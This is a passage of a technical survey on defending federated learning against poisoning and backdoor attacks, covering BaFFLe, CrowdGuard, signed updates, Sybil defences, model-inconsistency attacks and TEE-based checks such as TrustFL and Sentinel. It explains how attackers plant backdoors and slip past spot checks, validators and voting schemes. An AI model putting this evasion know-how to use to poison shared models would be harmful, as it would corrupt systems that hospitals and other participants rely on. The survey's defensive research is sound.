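*BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) has clients check the result of each round. The server sends the new global model and a series of recently accepted ones to a randomly chosen group of clients. Each client runs the models on its own data and calculates how the error rate for each class changed from one model to the next. Honest updates change these rates only slightly, whereas a new backdoor tends to raise them for one or a few classes. If the latest change is an outlier compared with the earlier ones, the client votes to reject the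 new model. The server discards the round if at least q clients vote to reject.

Suppose that a of the n validating clients are malicious. If q were no larger than a, they could veto every honest round. If q were larger than n − a, the honest clients could not reject a poisoned model without the attackers' help. The server therefore needs

a < q ≤ n − a.

With ten validators, three of them malicious, q can be anything from 4 to 7.

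This calculation assumes that honest validators always judge correctly, but they often cannot when data is spread unevenly across clients. A client that has no pictures of cars, for example, will not notice if the model starts to misclassify some of them. In the tests, up to five of the ten validators missed a carefully hidden backdoor. The honest validators who notice a backdoor must outnumber the malicious ones, so a bare honest majority is not enough. If half of the honest validators miss it, Andreina and colleagues calculate that at most three of the ten can be malicious. In one version of the scheme, a client that never replies can also help the attacker, because the server accepts the model unless enough clients object.

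The experiments used a single attacking client and a semantic backdoor in CIFAR-10. With a history of 20 models and q = 5, the clients caught every poisoned update and wrongly rejected fewer than 5% of honest rounds. When the server also voted, at least 95% of the attacks designed to evade the check failed. The attacker could make the model behave normally on the attacker's own clean data but did not have the validators' data.

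Rieger and colleagues later tested BaFFLe against an attack that keeps the poisoned model close to a normal one, and the attack success rate was 80%. The test may be a little unfair, because they began at round 100 and allowed 30 clean rounds, whereas Andreina and colleagues waited about 500 rounds when training from scratch. An immature model changes too much for the check to be reliable. But Rieger and colleagues also make the more basic objection that BaFFLe examines only the model's final answers, which a good backdoor leaves unchanged on clean inputs.

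The validators see only the averaged model, so BaFFLe works with secure aggregation. It still relies on the server to count the votes correctly and send the clients a genuine history.

### How CrowdGuard inspects local models

BaFFLe discards a round's honest updates along with the poisoned one. To remove only the poisoned update, clients would have to inspect each other's local models, and a malicious client could use that access to extract private data. CrowdGuard, which Rieger and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in 2024, uses TEEs to prevent this. Its main setting is a group of organisations such as hospitals, each with a TEE. It assumes that the attacker controls fewer than half of the clients, both in each round and overall. A second adversary, who wants the clients' private data, may control the server and some clients.

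Before training, each client starts an enclave containing the validation program and gives it the client's private dataset. The server checks these enclaves' attestation reports. The clients also check the attestation report of the server's enclave, which runs the aggregation program. Without that second check, a dishonest server could send fake validation requests and use the replies to learn about the clients' data.

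In each round, every client trains a local model and sends it, encrypted, to the server's enclave, which forwards all the models to the clients' enclaves. A client cannot read the models its own enclave is examining.

Each enclave runs its client's data through the global model and every local model, and records the output of every layer. Rieger and colleagues argue that a backdoor must change the output of at least some layers before the last, even on clean inputs. For each example and layer, the enclave measures how far the local model's output is from the global model's. It divides this distance by the corresponding distance for its own client's model, which serves as the reference. If the ratio is r, the score is

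h = sign(r − 1) · (r − 1)².

A ratio of 1 gives a score of 0, a ratio of 1.5 gives 0.25 and a ratio of 3 gives 4, so large differences stand out. The enclave averages the scores over the examples in each class. It calculates everything twice, once with the cosine distance and once with the Euclidean distance, because a backdoor may change the direction of a layer's output or only its length.

The enclave then reduces each model's scores to one number using principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the models differ most. If most models are honest, the median of these numbers should be typical of an honest model, and if all of them are, the numbers should be spread similarly above and below the median. Three statistical tests compare the two sides by mean, variance and overall distribution, each at the 0.01 significance level. Two further checks look for outliers.

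If any of the five raises an alarm, the enclave divides the models into two clusters, discards the smaller one and tests the rest again. Repeating this can catch attackers whose models do not all fall into one cluster because they plant different backdoors. The enclave stops when there are no more alarms or when it has discarded almost half of the models. It then sends the server a vote on each model, and always votes for its own client's model.

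Under simple majority voting, one honest client's mistake could let a poisoned model through. Suppose 9 of 20 clients are malicious and vote to accept every model. If one of the 11 honest clients overlooks a poisoned model, only 10 clients vote against it, which is not a majority, so the model is accepted. CrowdGuard instead uses what Rieger and colleagues call stacked clustering, which treats each client's list of votes as a unit. The server's enclave sorts the lists into two clusters, keeps the larger one and takes the most common list in it as the verdict. It then removes the models that this list rejects and averages the others. When Rieger and colleagues tested this example, majority voting let through one of the nine poisoned models, while stacked clustering stopped all nine.

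### Detection rates and running time

The default test had 20 clients, nine of them malicious. Each had 2,560 images from CIFAR-10, and the mix of classes varied greatly from client to client. The attackers planted a backdoor for cars in front of a striped background and trained their models to stay close to normal ones. Without a defence, the attack success rate after the round was 80%. CrowdGuard rejected all nine poisoned models and no honest ones, which brought the rate down to 0%. Main-task accuracy was 62.0%, the same as without an attack.

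Detection was also perfect in almost all the other tests, which covered handwritten digits, pixel triggers, two backdoors at once and groups of 100 clients with up to 49 attackers. The exception was the first round of training, when the model still had random parameters. Rieger and colleagues write that CrowdGuard accepted every model in that round, but their results table shows it rejecting every honest one. In either case, they found that the backdoor did not take hold and that detection was perfect from the next round on.

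CrowdGuard's designers also tested it against attackers who knew the defence. One kind kept the poisoned model's parameters close to those of the global model, and the other imitated the layer outputs of a clean model. CrowdGuard caught both, most likely because the attackers could not tune their models to the other clients' data. All these results come from the designers' own tests on two datasets of small images. A larger network might also strain an enclave's memory, since even the small one they tested needed 94,218 numbers per example to hold the layer outputs of the global model and one local model.

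Validating 20 models took an average of 29.5 seconds in an Intel SGX enclave, compared with 18.1 seconds on the processor without an enclave and 12.8 seconds with a graphics chip. Running the models on the client's data took most of the time, and attestation took only 0.1 seconds. The delay is small for a few hospitals that train for much longer than this in each round.

The number of examinations grows with the square of the number of clients, because every enclave examines every model. Twenty clients need about 400 examinations per round, and a thousand would need a million. Rieger and colleagues suggest that a large system could pick a random subset of clients as validators, but malicious clients could then form a majority of that subset. If the server picks 50 out of 1,000 clients, this almost never happens when 20% of all clients are malicious, but it happens in about 5% of draws when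 40% are.

### Honest code can produce dishonest votes

An attestation report can show that a client's enclave loaded the official validation program, which establishes code integrity. The server also needs vote integrity, meaning that the votes reflect what the program would have found on honest data. Code integrity does not guarantee vote integrity because the client supplies the data. A malicious client can make the official program return a misleading vote by giving its enclave data that make a poisoned model look normal or an honest one look suspicious.

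Rieger and colleagues write that CrowdGuard's client enclaves guarantee the confidentiality of the models but not the integrity of the votes, and their analysis assumes that malicious clients can submit any votes. CrowdGuard's resistance to false votes therefore comes from its stacked clustering, which needs an honest majority. FLAME, which uses no trusted hardware at the clients, also assumes an honest majority.

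An honest majority may not always be enough. The final verdict is the most common list of votes, so the honest clients who submit identical lists must outnumber the attackers who agree on a slightly different one. With 11 honest clients and nine attackers, if three honest clients each made a different small mistake, there would be eight correct lists and nine false ones. The first clustering step might remove the false lists, but it might not if they closely resemble the honest ones. Rieger and colleagues argue that the second step handles such votes, but the attackers in their comparison of voting rules accepted everything or rejected everything, which makes their lists easy to separate from the honest ones.

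The client enclaves allow the inspection without exposing everyone's models. An attacker who broke into the enclave on its own machine could read the other clients' models and perhaps learn to imitate them, but its votes would be no worse than the design already allows for. A break-in at the server's enclave would be more serious for backdoor detection, because the attacker could ignore the votes and change the average.

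Rieger and colleagues put attacks on TEEs out of scope and assume all TEEs are trustworthy. They point out that known attacks leak data slowly relative to the size of a model and that countermeasures exist. They concede that an attacker who extracted an enclave's keys could fake a TEE, in which case the attestation reports would no longer protect the other clients' models.

CrowdGuard allows clients to train inside the TEE as well, but does not require it. According to Rieger and colleagues, training there would help keep the training data confidential but would take more computing time. The defence evaluates the finished model, so it needs no evidence of how the client produced it.

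## What does a signature on an update prove?

Most of the defences described so far assume that the server knows which client sent which update and that nobody altered it on the way. Digital signatures can secure this, but a valid signature proves only that someone with access to the private key signed exactly those bytes. It does not prove who had the key, when they signed or how they produced the bytes.

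This guarantee assumes that nobody can forge a signature. A large quantum computer could break RSA and other common signature algorithms. *Enhancing Quantum Security over Federated Learning via Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Li, Chen and Liu, 2024) tests three replacements that should resist one. The models were equally good with all three. Dilithium was the fastest, but the differences in speed mattered little for larger models, because training them took far longer than signing.

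Li and colleagues distinguish outsiders, who tamper with messages between clients and the server, from insiders, who are clients themselves. Their scheme addresses only outsiders and assumes that the clients and the server are honest.

### What the client should sign

An encrypted connection already prevents most tampering between a client and the server. Signatures are useful when updates pass through a relay or sit in storage, and they leave a record that the server can check later. How much they protect depends on what the client signs. A sound signature from client i in round t is

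σ = Sign(kᵢ, H(i, t, H(Gₜ), H(uᵢ)))

where kᵢ is the client's private key, H is a hash function, Gₜ is the global model the client received and uᵢ is its update. The server hashes its own copy of the global model and the update it received, checks the round number, looks up the public key of client i and verifies the signature. Leaving out any of the four fields lets an attack back in.

The hash of the update prevents tampering in transit. Without it, an attacker on the network could replace the update and keep the signature.

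Including the client's name in the signed message helps prevent impersonation, but only if the server also checks that the signing key belongs to that client. Suppose the server accepts a signature from any registered key and reads the sender's name from an unsigned label. A malicious client could then sign a poisoned update with its own key and label it with a hospital's name, and the hospital would get the blame. Signing the name would not stop this by itself, because the attacker can sign a false one. To check the name against the key, the server needs a reliable directory of keys.

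The round number prevents replay. Without it, someone who recorded an update in round 12 could submit it again in round 40, and the signature would still verify. The recorded update might be poisoned, from a computer its owner has since repaired. The server should also accept only one update per client per round, and if it trains several models, the message has to include which model the update is for.

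The hash of the global model shows which model the client claims to have started from, and an update makes sense only relative to that model. Suppose a parameter is 0.50 in the current model but 0.40 in the old copy a client received. The client trains it to 0.52 and returns an update of 0.12. If this were the only client, the server would move the parameter to 0.62 instead of 0.52. The hash lets the server detect the mismatch and drop the update. A malicious client can still sign the correct hash and train from a different model, so the hash protects honest clients from a stale or altered download but shows little about where a dishonest client started.

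The global model normally changes every round, so its hash would expose many replays even without a round number. But in BaFFLe, for example, the server discards a round that the clients reject and starts again from the same model. An update replayed from the rejected round would have the right model hash, so only the round number would reveal the replay.

In Li and colleagues' scheme, clients sign only the update and the server signs only the model. Unless the connection itself prevents replay, an outsider could resend an old update to the server or an old model to a client, and the signature would still be valid.

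### A valid signature on a backdoored update

In the earlier model replacement example, an attacker submits an update of 2.00 to one parameter so that the average moves by 0.02. Suppose this attacker is a registered client. It signs its own name, the current round number, the hash of the correct global model and the hash of the poisoned update. The server recomputes the hashes, finds that everything matches and accepts the update. The signature scheme has worked correctly, because this client did send this update.

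The signature may help later if the server discovers the backdoor. If the server has kept the individual updates and can work out which one caused the damage, it can show which key signed that update and exclude the client. The client can still claim that somebody stole its key. With secure aggregation, the server can check who sent each masked message but cannot see the update under the mask.

### A scheme presented as control-flow attestation

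Evidence that the client ran the right program would be more useful. Control-flow attestation, developed for embedded devices, is meant to provide this evidence while a program is running. A trusted component on the device records and signs the path the program takes through its code, and a verifier compares that path with the permitted ones. This can reveal that an attacker diverted a program whose code was correct when it started.

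*Securing Federated Learning with Control-Flow Attestation* (Alsulaimawi, 2024) proposes applying this idea to federated learning. Each client sends its update, a hash of the update and a signature on that hash. The server verifies the signature and averages the updates, giving more weight to clients with more data. The signature does not cover the client's name, the round number, the global model or the size of the client's dataset. Anyone who can change the dataset size in transit could therefore multiply an update's influence without invalidating the signature.

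The control-flow part is a function that returns 1 if the current point in the program belongs to a set of expected checkpoints and 0 otherwise. Alsulaimawi does not specify which component records that point or how the server could tell that the record is genuine. If the client's own software reports it, a malicious client can report the expected checkpoints. The function also checks each point separately, so a program that skips a step or runs the steps in the wrong order would pass, although Alsulaimawi writes that the sequence will be verified.

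According to the security proof, a poisoner would have to reproduce the legitimate control flow exactly, which the proof assumes is infeasible. But a client that poisons only its data runs the official program unchanged, so it reproduces that control flow automatically.

Alsulaimawi reports a 100% success rate for integrity verification and authentication over five rounds, on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. This rate covers signature and hash checks, so a correctly signed update containing a backdoor would count as a success. Alsulaimawi also reports up to 95% accuracy under model poisoning, but doesn't say how many clients attacked or whether they had valid keys. If the attackers had no valid keys, the test shows only that signatures block outsiders.

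The design therefore signs a hash of the update but does not measure how the client computed the update. That measurement would have to come from something the client cannot control, such as a trusted execution environment (TEE).

### One attacker with many keys

Creating a key pair takes a fraction of a second, so an attacker can create a thousand of them, and each will produce valid signatures. Signatures therefore stop a Sybil attack only if somebody controls which keys may take part.

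Very few fake clients (Sybils) can be enough to poison a model. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, trained a model with ten honest clients, each holding images of a single handwritten digit. They added Sybils holding images of 1s labelled as 7s. The final model classified 35.9% of 1s as 7s with one Sybil and 96.2% with two. Only one honest client had any 1s, so the two Sybils outnumbered it on that digit even though ten of the twelve clients were honest.

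Their defence, FoolsGold, assumes that the attacker can get past any account checks, and looks for Sybils in the updates instead. The server adds up each client's updates over the rounds to get a history hᵢ. In simplified form, the client's weight in the average is

wᵢ = 1 − max cos(hᵢ, hⱼ)

where the maximum runs over all other clients j. Two Sybils whose histories have a cosine similarity of 0.95 each receive a weight of 0.05, while an honest client whose closest match is 0.20 receives 0.80. Single updates are too noisy for this comparison, but over many rounds the Sybils' common goal makes their histories converge. The full method also includes a "pardoning" step for honest clients that happen to resemble a Sybil. It then rescales the weights so that the highest is 1, which presumes, as *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) notes, that at least one client is honest.

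Krum and FLAME treat similar updates as a sign of honesty, whereas FoolsGold treats them as a sign of collusion. *ProDiGy* (2025) describes this as a general conflict between defences against Byzantine clients and defences against Sybils. Krum works best if honest clients have similar data, and FoolsGold works best if their data differ. FoolsGold is not designed to catch a lone attacker, because no other attacker is sending similar updates.

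FoolsGold can work without an honest majority, but it needs an honest server that can see every update and at least one honest client with data for each class. It compares every pair of clients, so a thousand clients require about 500,000 comparisons. The peer-reviewed version, *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings* (2020), appeared at the RAID security conference.

In *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026) tested FoolsGold again on hospital records. They split the records among ten simulated hospitals, which trained a model to predict in-hospital deaths, and added up to 15 Sybils. FoolsGold stopped Sybils that sent similar updates but failed when each Sybil's update varied independently, which in the main test lowered the updates' expected cosine similarity from 1 to 0.5. Krum, the trimmed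 mean and the median worked while the Sybils were a minority. Every defence based on the content of the updates failed when half of the participants were Sybils trained on real records with inverted labels.

### Controlling who can register

Unlike anonymous internet users, hospitals are licensed by public authorities. Tertulino and colleagues use this licensing in a framework called TBFL. An issuer, such as a licensing board or health ministry, checks a hospital's documents and signs a credential for the hospital's key. A registry program on a blockchain accepts entries only from hospitals with a valid credential. In each round, a hospital records the hash of its trained model in the registry and sends the model to the server. The server uses a model only if its hash matches one recorded for that hospital in that round.

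Credentials also need protection against replay. They are public once on the blockchain, so anyone could resubmit an old one to reinstate a hospital the issuer has excluded. The registry therefore rejects credentials issued before the hospital's last exclusion.

The registry rejected every Sybil, and the model performed as well as without an attack even when 60% of the would-be participants were Sybils. This largely follows from the design, because a Sybil without a credential cannot contribute to the averaged model. Tertulino and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker now has to deceive or corrupt the issuer instead of generating a key. They assume that the issuer is honest and that the server uses exactly the models the registry admitted. An honest server could check the credentials itself, so the blockchain mainly adds a record that others can audit. Using the blockchain increased training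 time by about 1% on a local test network.

The registry did not stop hospitals with valid credentials from poisoning the model. When the one or two largest hospitals trained on inverted labels, the registry failed with plain averaging but withstood the attack when combined with the median. The combination works because the registry keeps out fake clients that would otherwise outnumber the honest ones, leaving a dishonest minority that the median can tolerate. None of these attacks planted a backdoor, though.

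No authority licenses phones. A registry could admit one key per device, but an attacker with a hundred phones would still have a hundred keys.

### One anonymous update per round

Signing with a named key also creates a record of who took part and when. For a car that sends updates to roadside equipment, this record could reveal where it has been. A group signature avoids this problem. Each registered member signs with its own secret key, but anyone can check the signature with the group's single public key and learns only that some member signed.

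With complete anonymity, one member could submit a hundred updates without anybody noticing. Linkable group signatures make it possible to tell when two signatures come from the same member. *BlocksecRT-DETR* (Tahera, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) limits this linking to a single round, in a system that trains an object detector on data from vehicles and roadside cameras. Roadside units check the signatures and discard a second update from the same client in the same round, but they cannot link a client's updates across rounds.

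Tahera and colleagues do not specify how they build the signature, but one known approach extends the arithmetic of Schnorr's protocol. Each client has a secret number x. Everyone hashes the round number t to get a public number gₜ. The client attaches the tag gₜˣ to its signature, along with a zero-knowledge proof that it calculated the tag from a registered secret. If it signs twice in one round, the two tags are identical. In the next round gₜ is different, and nobody can practically tell that the old and new tags come from the same x.

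The method limits each key to one update per round, so it prevents Sybil attacks only if every client has a single key. A trusted certificate authority issues the keys at the start. The rule doesn't limit the size of an update, so a client could still submit one a hundred times larger than normal, although Tahera and colleagues claim that the rule strictly bounds each client's influence. They accept that a client can poison the model through a valid update, and their experiments measured speed and accuracy without any attack. In a simulation, signing an update took 27.8 milliseconds and checking one took 35.6.

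Anonymity between rounds also prevents defences such as FoolsGold and FedSurrogate from accumulating evidence about each client. The server can't exclude the sender of a poisoned update from later rounds either, unless some authority can reveal who signed it.

### When the server sends different models to different clients

If the server also signs the model it sends out, clients can check that the model came from the server unaltered. But the signature doesn't prove that all clients received the same model, because the server can validly sign two different models and send each to a different group of clients.

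Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021) showed in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* that a malicious server can defeat secure aggregation by sending clients different models in the same round. Designers of secure aggregation protocols assume that an attacker cannot control honest clients' inputs. This assumption fails in federated learning because each client calculates its update from the model the server sent. The server can therefore send models that make every update except the target's uninformative. In the earlier example, three clients held the values 5, 7 and 9, and the server learned only their sum, 21. If the server can force the second and third values to zero, the sum is 5, which is the first client's value.

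The attacker needs control of the server but no help from any client. The attack takes one round, works with any number of clients and succeeds even if the secure aggregation protocol is perfect. Clients whose updates are entirely zero could notice and refuse to continue. A subtler version affects as few as two parameters and tests whether the target's data contain a particular example. In tests on small images, it was about 99% accurate for batches of up to 128 images, and clients could not reliably detect it.

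These are attacks on privacy, but sending clients different models can also undermine backdoor defences. In BaFFLe, for instance, a malicious server could send the validating clients a clean model and everyone else a backdoored one.

Pasquini and colleagues propose that clients compare the models they received, or hashes of them, and stop if any differ. But clients normally communicate only through the server, so a malicious server could replace each hash with the one the recipient expects. Each client therefore has to sign its hash, and the others have to verify the signature. The signed message should include the round number, because otherwise the server could reuse signatures from an earlier round.

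The clients also need a directory of public keys that the server does not control. If the server supplied the keys, it could substitute its own and sign false hashes in other clients' names. Pasquini and colleagues suggest a trusted certification authority and note that the main secure aggregation protocols already need one. Without one, the server could run a Sybil attack, surrounding a single real client with fake ones and subtracting their known values from the sum.

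Comparing hashes can require an extra exchange of messages in each round, which is a problem for phones that may soon go offline. The same paper describes a way to avoid this exchange, in which each client derives the mask it shares with another client from both their shared secret and the model it received. The masks cancel as usual if both clients received the same model. Otherwise, one might add 30 while the other subtracts 64, and the server gets a meaningless sum. This method also relies on an independent key directory.

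In *RLSA-PFL* (Sultan, Bo and colleagues, 2025), several intermediate servers pass a short authentication code for the global model to all clients. Each client checks the codes against its own copy of the model and against each other, and stops taking part if it finds a mismatch. An honest intermediate server gives everyone the same code, which in practice can match only one model. The scheme therefore needs at least one honest intermediate server and two honest clients, as well as certified keys.

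All of these checks detect differences between the clients' models. If the server sends the same backdoored model to everyone, the hashes agree and training continues.

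## Can trusted hardware prove that a client trained as instructed?

A client with a registered key can sign an update without having trained at all. The server would like evidence that the update came from the prescribed training. Honest training computes

u = T(G, D, h, r)

where T is the training program, G is the round's global model, D is the client's dataset, h stands for settings such as the learning rate, and r stands for the program's random choices. An attacker can replace T, change h, poison D or edit the update u afterwards. An attestation report from the moment a program starts covers T and perhaps h. The server still needs something that ties this particular u to that program.

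Researchers have proposed at least four ways to use trusted hardware to check a client's training. *SecFL* (Quoc and Fetzer, 2021) runs all of the training inside an enclave. TrustFL, presented in *Enabling Execution Assurance of Federated Learning at Untrusted Participants* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, INFOCOM 2020), leaves the training outside and has a TEE repeat random parts of it. Sentinel, presented in *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), monitors the training program while it runs. *VerifiableFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2024, revised February 2026) attests the inputs and outputs of every task. The system was first called *ExclaveFL* (2024).

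| Design | What the hardware checks or records | What stays outside |
|---|---|---|
| SecFL | The program and the input files that the training enclave loads | How the client chose the contents of those files |
| TrustFL | Random parts of the training, repeated in a TEE | Every part that the TEE does not pick |
| Sentinel | The program's path and its changes to important variables | The training itself, and the data before the program loads them |
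| VerifiableFL | The code of each task and hashes of its inputs and outputs | Whether the committed dataset was honest |

### All training inside an enclave

In SecFL, local training and aggregation both run in Intel SGX enclaves. The clients first agree on policies that name the permitted code and input data. A program called the Security Policy Manager enforces these policies from its own enclave, which the clients can attest. It checks each client's attestation report before releasing the keys that decrypt the training code. The client's enclave sends its update over an encrypted connection that ends inside the server's enclave.

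Only the two enclaves hold the session key for that connection, so an update that arrives over it must have come from the attested code. A client that controls its own operating system can block the update but cannot replace it. The attacker can't multiply the update by a hundred or add a term to the loss function, because either change would require a different program with a different measurement.

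A SecFL policy can also fix the dataset, since it identifies a computation by its hash and by the contents of the files it may read. Quoc and Fetzer write that SecFL ensures correct input data and that attestation can detect all malicious clients. The second claim is too strong, because a hash can show that a hospital used the files named in the policy, but not that those files were free of poisoned examples from the start. The other hospitals have never seen the files, so they can't check.

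Another suggestion is to run copies of the global training with random subsets of clients, to find clients whose presence makes the model worse. This might expose sabotage, but it would probably miss a backdoor, which leaves the model's ordinary accuracy intact.

SecFL's guarantee depends on SGX keeping secrets, because anyone who extracted the session key could send any update in the enclave's name. The SecFL paper, a short description of a demonstration, gives no running times. Casella, Colonnelli and colleagues (2024), in *A Performance Analysis for Confidential Federated Learning*, later ran the same underlying software, OpenFL, in SGX enclaves and found that training took about twice as long.

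### Rechecking random steps

SGX protects only computation that runs on the main processor, so a client that trains entirely inside it cannot use a graphics chip (GPU). TrustFL avoids this limit by training on whatever hardware is fastest and using the TEE to spot-check the training.

A client that knew in advance which parts the TEE would check could do only those parts honestly. The survey *Towards Verifiable Federated Learning* (Zhang and Yu, 2022) explains that, before a client learns whether it will be checked, TrustFL therefore makes it commit to the rounds it claims to have finished. TrustFL also uses a fixed rule to select different training data for every round, so old updates do not fit a new round and the TEE can work out which data the client should have used.

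To see what spot checks can achieve, suppose local training takes 100 steps and the client commits to the model's parameters after each step. The TEE picks ten steps at random, repeats each from its committed starting point and compares the results. If the attacker altered five steps, the chance that the TEE misses all five is

(90 · 89 · 88 · 87 · 86) / (100 · 99 · 98 · 97 · 96) ≈ 0.584.

If the TEE checks 10 of 100 training steps at random and the attacker has altered five, the chance that it misses all five is 90/100 × 89/99 × 88/98 × 87/97 × 86/96, or about 0.584. The check therefore catches the attacker about 42% of the time. If the attacker alters five steps in each of ten rounds and the checks are independent, the chance of escaping every time is 0.584¹⁰, or about 0.5%, so the TEE has about a 99.5% chance of catching the attacker at least once.

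These odds are good against free riders, who cheat to save computing time and gain little unless they cheat in many rounds. An attacker planting a backdoor may need to cheat in only one round. In the model replacement experiments described earlier, a single submission raised the attack success rate to almost 100%. An attacker who tries this once has a 58% chance of getting past the spot check. If the attempt comes near the end of training, few honest rounds remain to weaken the backdoor. An attacker who tries in every round until caught gets 1.4 poisoned updates through on average.

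The attacker may need to alter only one step, rather than five. A client can commit to any parameters, so it could train honestly for 99 steps and jump to the poisoned model in the remaining one. Ten random checks would find that step only 10% of the time. To reach 95% detection within one round, the TEE would have to repeat 45 steps if the attacker altered five, and 95 if the attacker altered one. Limiting how far a single step may move the model would help by forcing the attacker to spread the change over more steps.

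TrustFL may not check a round that a client claims to have trained until after the server has averaged the update into the global model. Catching the client at that point stops further attacks, but the server would still have to return to an earlier model or repair the current one to remove the backdoor.

### Deposits and faster checks

Zhang and Muhr (2021), in *TEE-based Selective Testing of Local Workers in Federated Learning Systems*, divide training into much smaller pieces. Each layer of a neural network performs the same kind of calculation many times on different numbers. The client computes all the results and commits to them with a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes in which each hash covers those below it. The top hash fixes every entry, and a few other hashes are enough to prove that any single entry belongs to the tree. A monitor in the client's TEE then picks a few calculations,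 requests their inputs and outputs, and repeats the calculations.

Zhang and Muhr show that two checks per stage are enough if clients care only about money. If c is the cost of computing a stage honestly and the TEE checks p calculations, the client has to put down a deposit of at least

c / (1 − e^−(p−1)).

With p = 2, this is about 1.6c. Faking many calculations saves a client more but makes it more likely to lose its deposit, and faking very few saves hardly anything, so a client earns the most by being honest.

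A backdoor attacker may care far more about planting the backdoor than about losing the deposit. If a stage has 10,000 calculations and the attacker falsifies one, two random checks have a 0.02% chance of finding it. One false number might do little harm, but we can't work out how many an attacker would need from a theorem about clients who want to save effort. The scheme also assumes that somebody trustworthy has signed every training record, as a hospital's authorised staff might sign medical data.

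In Zhang and Muhr's tests, the calculations for one convolutional layer with a 256 × 256 input took 74 milliseconds without protection and 77 milliseconds in an SGX enclave. With spot checks, they took 85 milliseconds outside the enclave and 0.36 milliseconds inside. Spot checks therefore reduced the time spent in the enclave but not the total time, although a client could speed up the outside part by running it in parallel.

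Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) speed up rechecking in *Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Integrity Verification for Federated Learning with TEEs* by moving the TEE's heaviest linear calculations to a GPU in the same machine. They report a speed-up of more than 13 times over existing schemes that retrain samples in a TEE. If that allowed 13 times as many checks in the same time, the TEE in the example above could repeat all 100 steps instead of ten.

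### How Sentinel monitors training

Sentinel covers the whole training run without repeating any of it. The organisation in charge of the training first adds recording instructions to the program's source code (instrumentation). On each client, a recorder inside a TEE collects the records. The prototype uses Arm TrustZone, which divides a processor into a secure world, where the recorder runs, and a normal world, where the training runs.

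One of the recorder's two kinds of record, the control-flow record, lists the jumps, function calls, returns and branches the program takes. The server compares this list with the permitted paths and stops at the first mismatch. Many control-flow schemes store only a running hash of the path, but Sentinel can keep the full record because a training program repeats the same few operations so regularly.

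Checking control flow alone would miss an attacker who overwrites the model's parameters in memory while the program follows its normal path. Sentinel therefore also records how the program uses important variables. The learning rate, the batch size and the loaded dataset should stay constant, so the program makes them read-only before training begins. The model's parameters, the gradients and the loss change during training, so the server checks that each changed in the right way. For example, only the optimiser, which applies the gradients, may change the parameters.

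At the end of the round the TEE signs

σ = Sign(k, H(F, V, u, c))

where k is the TEE's private key, F is the control-flow record, V is the variable record, u is the update and c is the challenge, the server's nonce for this client and round. Because the signature covers u, the client can't swap in a different update after the recorder has finished.

Alsulaimawi's scheme does not specify which component would record the program's path. Sentinel does, but its recorder depends on software outside the TEE. Zhang, Jin and colleagues include the instrumentation in the trusted computing base, along with the privileged code that enforces it, such as the code that manages memory permissions. Their typical attacker exploits a software flaw to break into an honest client's device, such as a drone or sensor on a battlefield. A malicious owner who controls the operating system could be harder to defend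 against, because they might be able to change the memory permissions, and Sentinel's guarantee assumes that nobody does.

### Sentinel's test results

Zhang, Jin and colleagues simulated 100 clients that trained for 30 rounds on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. In the non-IID tests, each client had pictures from only half of the classes. The attackers tried to plant backdoors either by redirecting the program to a malicious optimiser or by replacing the honest update with a poisoned one without changing the program's execution path.

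With Sentinel, the attack success rate was 0% in all eight targeted tests. The other defences did much worse. When attackers replaced updates on non-IID CIFAR-10, for example, the rate was 67.8% with plain averaging, 99.9% with Krum, 69.0% with the trimmed mean and 26.5% with FLTrust. Krum may have done so badly because the attackers tailored the poisoned updates to it.

The eight zeros come from two kinds of attack that alter execution, which Sentinel is designed to detect. Once the server has excluded every client that altered execution, only honest updates remain. No attacker in the tests ran the official program unchanged on mislabelled pictures. Sentinel doesn't make the dataset read-only until the program has loaded it, so a client that poisons its files beforehand would produce a normal record. Zhang, Jin and colleagues claim protection against data poisoning, but this can only mean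 tampering after loading. They also don't say how many of the 100 clients were malicious.

Another set of tests used untargeted attacks, which aim to make the whole model worse. Sentinel had the highest accuracy in only five of the eight cases in the paper's table, although the text describes it as the most accurate in these tests. On IID CIFAR-10 with the malicious optimiser, Sentinel's accuracy was 67.2%, while the median, the trimmed mean and Bulyan (a rule that combines ideas from Krum and the trimmed mean) all reached at least 68.3%. When the attackers replaced updates, the median beat Sentinel by 1.6 percentage points on IID data and by 0.5 on non-IID data.

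The table also gives Krum accuracies of 88.5% and 84.0% on CIFAR-10 under the attack that replaced updates. These are probably errors, since no other method exceeded 69% on this dataset and Krum's best accuracy in the targeted tests was only about 50%. Even excluding these figures, Sentinel was not the most accurate in those three cases, though the differences are too small to matter much in practice.

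Zhang, Jin and colleagues measured Sentinel's overhead by training small image and text models on Raspberry Pi 5 computers. Sentinel increased running time by 8.7% to 20% and memory use by less than 1%. One pass over 256 CIFAR-10 pictures, for example, took 18.2 seconds instead of 15.2. One of the twelve entries is inconsistent, because an increase from 8.20 to 9.37 seconds is 14.3%, not the printed 18.7%, but this doesn't affect the overall range. The records took up at most 119 kilobytes, and the server needed at most 6.3 milliseconds to check them, so it could check 100 such clients in under a second.

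### Enclaves without secrets

Guo and colleagues make two objections to using ordinary TEEs for this purpose. First, the usual attestation report covers only the program's start, so it gives little evidence about a particular round. Second, TEEs depend on secrets to prove anything. In SecFL, for example, the server trusts an update because only the enclave should know the session key. Side-channel attacks infer such secrets from clues such as a program's timing or memory access pattern. An attacker who obtains the key this way can impersonate the enclave without altering its code.

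*ExclaveFL* uses exclaves, environments that protect code and data from tampering but let the machine's operator read them. The only secret is the key that signs attestation reports, which stays in a separate security processor that software cannot read. Side channels in the main processor can therefore reveal the computation, but not the key needed to forge a report. Guo and colleagues reviewed known TEE vulnerabilities and found that most break confidentiality, so exclaves should be immune to them. Attacks that alter computations or extract the key from the security processor remain a threat.

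Clients lose little by giving up confidentiality. A hospital can already read its own data, and it receives the global model in ordinary federated learning. On the server, the operator of an exclave can read every update, so clients that want privacy need to add noise or use secure aggregation. A design such as CrowdGuard could not use exclaves at the clients, because its enclaves have to hide each client's model from the other clients.

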